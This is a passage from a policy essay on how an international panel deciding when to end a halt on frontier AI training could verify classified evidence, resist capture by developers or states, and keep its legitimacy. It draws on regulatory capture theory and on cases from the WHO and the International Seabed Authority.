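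The body could set up a small sub-panel of members with security clearances to review classified findings on weapons, which would keep dangerous details from most of the staff. But governments grant clearances, and neither the United States nor China would readily clear the other's citizens. The likely result is separate American and Chinese sub-panels, each reading its own country's secrets. If three members of a nine-member panel said that a secret finding ruled out Canada's training run, the other six would have to take their word or ignore them.

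Inspectors can sometimes check a claim without seeing the secret information behind it. Between 1996 and 2002 the US, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from nuclear weapons inside a closed container and show only a green or red light. The expert body could similarly run an agreed test on a sealed computer at the laboratory and receive only the score. Both sides would have to trust the computer, though, and states never put the plutonium equipment into regular use. The body also couldn't tell from a score why a model failed, so this method would suit a certification trigger better than an open-ended judgment about safety.

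Parallel national reviews, which the MIRI agreement includes, address Beijing's doubts most directly because its own experts would examine the evidence. If American and Chinese teams each approved 10% of unsafe systems and made independent mistakes, only 1% of unsafe systems would pass both. In practice, the share would be higher because the teams would see much the same evidence and share some blind spots. Requiring two approvals would also make it harder to resume training. If each team approved 90% of safe systems, again with independent mistakes, only 81% would pass both.

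A government that simply wanted to stop Canada could also claim to have secret evidence against it. Each team should therefore have to say which part of the safety case it rejects and show its evidence to at least a few examiners the other side accepts. Most other countries could not do their own review, so they would still depend on the published summary.

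## How could the body be captured or lose legitimacy?

Governments that see only a published summary have to trust the people who wrote it. That trust would be misplaced if the body had been captured, meaning that a developer or state with a stake in the outcome had steered its decision. Governments could also stop trusting a body that had done nothing wrong, and it would then lose its legitimacy, the general acceptance that it has the right to decide.

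### What counts as capture?

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). In his account, governments supply rules to firms in exchange for campaign money, jobs and help winning votes. Firms usually want rules that keep competitors out more than they want subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer.

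Firms often have more influence over regulators than the public does because they have more at stake than any one voter. Suppose that resuming training a year early would bring an AI company $5 billion and expose each of a billion people to a risk that they would pay $10 to avoid. The public would lose $10 billion, twice what the company gained. But the company could spend $100 million on lobbying and, if it succeeded, still gain $4.9 billion, while hardly anyone would spend a week studying compute limits to save $10.

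Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. He found that American states in the 1930s set stricter limits on trucks where railway freight journeys were short. Trucks competed with railways mainly on short routes, so he inferred that the railways had obtained the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long freight journeys may have had fewer people, and so less reason to worry about heavy trucks. The US also deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article, which is hard to explain if established firms controlled the rules.

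Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry tried to cause this shift and plausibly succeeded. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls this definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede that proof is hard to find even in their best example, the board that once regulated American airlines.

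Their definition needs some changes to apply to a halt in AI training. It covers only capture by industry, although they accept that unions or activists can capture a regulator too. It also requires policy to go wrong "consistently or repeatedly", whereas a resumption body might make only one decision that mattered.

The treaty's wording would affect how easy it would be to prove capture. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an economics website, that the laws a legislature passes can serve as a measure of the public interest. If a treaty required Canada's system to withstand 1,000 hours of attack and the panel certified it after 600, critics could point to a clear departure from the treaty. If the treaty only told the panel to resume when the risk was acceptable, a captured panel could say that it judged the risk differently from its critics.

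### Who would want to steer the decision?

Carpenter and Moss distinguish the capture Stigler described, in which firms obtain rules that keep out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened. A body that decides when to end a halt could be captured in either way. Developers with a training run ready to start would gain from a weak test, and so would the states that host them. But a company selling the best permitted model might prefer a long halt, because no newcomer could train a larger model. A state whose laboratories had fallen behind might also want more time to catch up. People who oppose AI however safe it is would want nobody to pass the test, much as some members of the International Whaling Commission wanted no whaling.

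Developers may game the conditions for ending a halt, and Finke warns that others may spend money to keep the halt in place even after safe development becomes possible. A fixed expiry date would let both sides concentrate their lobbying around it.

| Channel | To resume too early | To prolong the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Nominate experts who already favour the laboratory's method | Nominate experts who would reject any method, or leave seats empty |
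| Budget | Threaten to stop paying after a refusal | Underfund testing so that requests pile up |
| Information | Show examiners only the successful tests | Publicise failures without their context |
| Agenda | Force a vote before testers finish | Add a new question at every meeting |
| Later careers | Offer examiners jobs at a developer | Offer them posts with a government or group that opposes resumption |

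Control of information is probably the hardest source of capture to prevent, because the panel can't produce most of the evidence itself. It also makes possible what Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture, in which regulators come to think like the people they deal with every day. Examiners who spent months inside laboratories might adopt a developer's idea of a normal failure. If they came mostly from groups that campaign about AI risk, they might lean the other way. Either could happen without a bribe, and it would be difficult to prove that anyone had intended it.

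For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence policy, 13 named advocacy, ten named influence over academics and nine named information management. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing regulation. The interviews show where informed people expect influence, but they don't measure how much there is.

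One case comes closer to the stricter test. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. The company clearly acted with intent, and the European Parliament's text left out wording that would have classified such systems as inherently high-risk. But other companies and some governments wanted similar changes, and the final law still placed duties on developers of general-purpose models.

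Critics have also questioned requests to slow down. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a slowdown, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked whether it was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to dominate the market before listing their shares, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cynic could add that a slowdown would let both companies spend less on their next models while they sold the current ones, and that costly safety rules would keep smaller competitors out.

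The companies' defenders can reply that a real halt would stop the leaders' own largest runs, and that investors are paying largely for future models. Competitors could also catch up below the limit as algorithms improved. Scientists with no shares in these companies, such as the signatories of the October open letter, have asked for strict oversight too. I think these points defend a halt in general better than they defend any particular proposal. A company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from it, but governments should still look closely at the details it suggests. For instance, a limit set just above the leader's newest model would protect that leader from its competitors.

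### The influenza advisers nobody could name

In June 2009 the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic, which triggered vaccine orders under some governments' contracts with manufacturers. The virus proved milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger to enrich the manufacturers.

Outsiders could not check the interests of the WHO's Emergency Committee members because the WHO kept their names secret. The only publicly known member was the chairman, John Mackenzie. He later testified that nobody in the pharmaceutical industry had approached him, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010). The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, said it seriously regretted the WHO's refusal to publish the members' names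 and interests.

The WHO published the committee members' names and declared interests on 10 August 2010, the day it ended the H1N1 emergency. Its *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists 14 members. Five of them and an outside adviser had declared interests. Arnold Monto of the University of Michigan had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 each, and a vaccine maker had given his research unit a grant for a clinical trial. Two British members ran laboratories that did contract work for manufacturers. A Canadian member advised the airlines' trade association, which presumably would have preferred a calmer response. The WHO decided that none of these ties justified excluding anyone.

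Meanwhile, an outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, had begun to review the WHO's actions. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions or tried to. The committee had full access to internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and companies. It found that the WHO had delayed the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which would have been unlikely if the WHO had been trying to help vaccine makers. The committee thought public health officials' habit of erring on the side of safety explained the decision better.

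On this evidence, the accusation fails Carpenter and Moss's test. The review has limits because the WHO's Director-General proposed it and anyone who exerted improper influence would probably have avoided leaving a record. But the critics produced no direct evidence either.

The reviewers still blamed the WHO for much of the suspicion. It had kept the members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure, and this "paradoxically fed suspicions" that it had something to hide. It had also edited some web pages without notice. One had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, although the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread. The edit made the pages more consistent, but it looked as though the WHO had loosened its definition of a pandemic. If an AI panel clarified its definition of a harmful answer without notice after Canada had applied, other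 governments would suspect the same thing.

The reviewers recommended publishing members' names and relevant ties when their appointment is proposed, and letting the public comment during a trial period. They also wanted the WHO to appoint an ethics officer. Member states endorsed the recommendations, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

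### The seabed secretariat and the mining companies

The International Seabed Authority, whose voting rule is one model for a presumptive recommendation, gives more reason for concern. In 2018 its secretary-general, Michael Lodge, appeared in a promotional video for DeepGreen, a mining company the Authority regulates, while the company was seeking investors. The Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) reports that he also told mining executives at a private meeting that year that he had no major concerns about their performance. Yet an internal summary from 2016 showed that some companies had collected only one biological sample for every 4,000 square miles of seabed. The Authority did not tell member states which companies had failed to report environmental data, so governments could not press those companies individually.

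Lipton later made a more serious allegation in *Secret data, tiny islands and a quest for treasure*, reporting that the Authority had given DeepGreen, a Canadian company by then called The Metals Company, access to prized sites in a part of the Pacific where mining was meant to benefit poor countries. According to IPS, a news agency, the investigation drew on interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents. These indicated that the Authority had supplied data identifying some of the most valuable areas and then set those areas aside for the company's future use.

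The Authority disputed the Los Angeles Times' findings through a lawyer, saying that Lodge's contacts with companies were proper and that it had little control over how others used his image. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022), the Authority also said that the secretariat's job was to check whether companies had reported their data accurately, not to judge the quality of the data.

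Some of this defence is reasonable. The Law of the Sea treaty requires the Authority to organise mining as well as protect the seabed, so its staff have to deal with mining companies. The Authority had not approved any commercial mining when Lodge left office at the end of 2024. The video shows poor judgment and closeness to industry, but it doesn't show that he changed a decision. The alleged handling of the sites is stronger evidence, because it concerns a specific benefit to one company. To prove capture, critics would still have to show that the company's efforts led to this benefit and that poor countries lost out as a result.

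Member states eventually replaced Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, who won the 2024 election by 79 votes to 34. Before the vote, Kiribati's ambassador offered her a job at the Authority if she withdrew. PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that the ambassador confirmed the offer and said Lodge had approved it. Lodge dismissed the allegations against him as rumours and gossip. Member states can therefore correct a secretariat's course through an election, but in this case they did so after Lodge had led it for eight years.

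Mining companies also gain influence through ordinary work. U4's *Navigating private sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority*, from an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes how they join the delegations of the states that sponsor them, attend annual meetings with the Authority and supply scientific data it needs. In 2024 and 2025, groups linked to these companies also applied to attend as non-governmental observers (U4 2026). U4 recommends rules on disclosure, conflicts of interest and lobbying. An AI body would need similar rules, because otherwise a developer could speak at its meetings as an applicant, through its government and through a research group it funds.

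### The United States leaves the WHO

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. In the executive order, he accused the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and of failing to reform or to show independence from its member states' political influence. He also complained that the US paid far more than China. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO called the stated reasons untrue.

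The complaint about COVID-19 had some basis. An independent panel requested by member states concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before the WHO declared one. But the committee's members were split that week and had little data, so the delay doesn't show that China controlled the decision. The complaint about money was weaker. Member states set compulsory dues mainly by the size of each economy. China's share was about 15% when Trump signed the order and later rose to about 20%, compared with 22% for the US. The much larger gap he cited came mostly from voluntary contributions.

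The US gave the WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, more than any other government. After the US announced its withdrawal, member states cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the WHO said it would lose more than 2,000 jobs, nearly a quarter of its workforce. Other donors were reducing aid at the same time, so the American withdrawal explains only part of these cuts. The US also left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025.

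A body can therefore lose a powerful member's trust and much of its funding even if no one shows that it was captured. Better evidence of its honesty may not win the member back. Some of the American complaints were about who paid and who had influence, so even a perfect scientific record would not have resolved them.

### If a major state rejects the findings

The WHO could continue with less money because most of its work in other countries doesn't need American consent. A halt to frontier AI training would be in danger much sooner. Suppose the expert body refuses an American company's request, and the president says that the body favours China and that the US will rely on its own scientists. China would then have to guess whether an American company will start a forbidden run, even if none has yet.

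China would have reason to prepare its own run if

q × D > K

where q is the chance that the US will resume training, D the damage to China of being caught unprepared and K the cost of preparing. If D is $100 billion and K is $20 billion, China prepares once q exceeds 20%. A presidential speech that raised its estimate from 10% to 40% would be enough. American officials might then see new Chinese data centres and take them as proof that China had never meant to keep the agreement.

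The greater danger is that a powerful state stops believing the experts when they say to wait, because it might then resume training. A government that rejected a finding that training could resume would do less immediate damage, because the halt would continue.

Companies can also look for a friendlier government. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The US has never joined the treaty that created the Seabed Authority. Within days The Metals Company applied for an American permit, although the Authority objected. Any benefit the company may have gained from its closeness to the secretariat didn't stop it from bypassing the Authority's process. A developer refused by an AI body might move to a country that rejected the body's findings, so other states would also need to control the supply of chips.

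The treaty could require inspectors to stay in every data centre, and the old compute limit to remain in force, for six months after a state formally rejects a decision, while a second panel reviews the case. China would then know whether the US was training, even if the two governments disagreed about whether it should. A state determined to leave could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would warn the others.

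### What safeguards leave open

Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators who served an industry. He wanted governments to change the agency's political support and reward its members for something other than serving the firms. The usual safeguards are meant to do this, but none does so fully.

Staggered terms prevent one government, or a group of allied governments, from replacing all the members at once. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one leaves each year, replacing a majority takes five years. But on a panel already split five to four, one appointment can change the majority. States could also refuse to fill a seat. A rule that members stay until their successors arrive would let the panel continue working, but it would also let a state keep a sympathetic member in place by blocking every replacement.

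Under assessed funding, states pay compulsory shares set by a formula, so no donor can attach conditions to its money. In 2022, WHO members agreed to work towards covering half of the organization's core budget this way by about 2030, up from less than a fifth. But compulsory shares can still go unpaid, as the American dues have. If the largest member paid 22% of the budget and then stopped, a reserve equal to one year's spending could replace its share for about four and a half years. Money from developers should go into the common budget as a fixed fee, so that the panel earns nothing extra by approving a request.

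Published reasons let outsiders check whether the panel applied the treaty's test, though a skilled panel could write plausible reasons for a decision it had reached on other grounds. Published names let outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but they also let lobbyists and angry members of the public know whom to approach. The WHO was trying to avoid that pressure in 2009. The panel could publish its members' names and every contact they had with developers, governments or campaigners about a pending case, while keeping its deliberations private.

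An outside review can test those reasons against the evidence. Fineberg's committee did this well, but it reported almost two years after the WHO had declared the pandemic. For a large training run, the reviewers would have to finish before the developer started. They would also need to come from outside the panel's circle of colleagues, and states might choose them by lot from a list agreed in advance. Random selection would make it harder to arrange a friendly review, but it wouldn't help if nearly everyone on the list shared the same assumptions.

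A rule that members can be removed only for cause protects a member who angers a powerful state, as it has so far protected Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve, but it protects a captured member equally well. A member who has privately agreed to join a developer after leaving the panel is hard to dismiss unless an investigator can prove the agreement. The treaty should therefore count undisclosed job talks and payments as cause, and give an independent tribunal the power to obtain records of them. A vote that one side dislikes should never count as cause, because governments would soon treat every unwelcome decision as evidence of capture.
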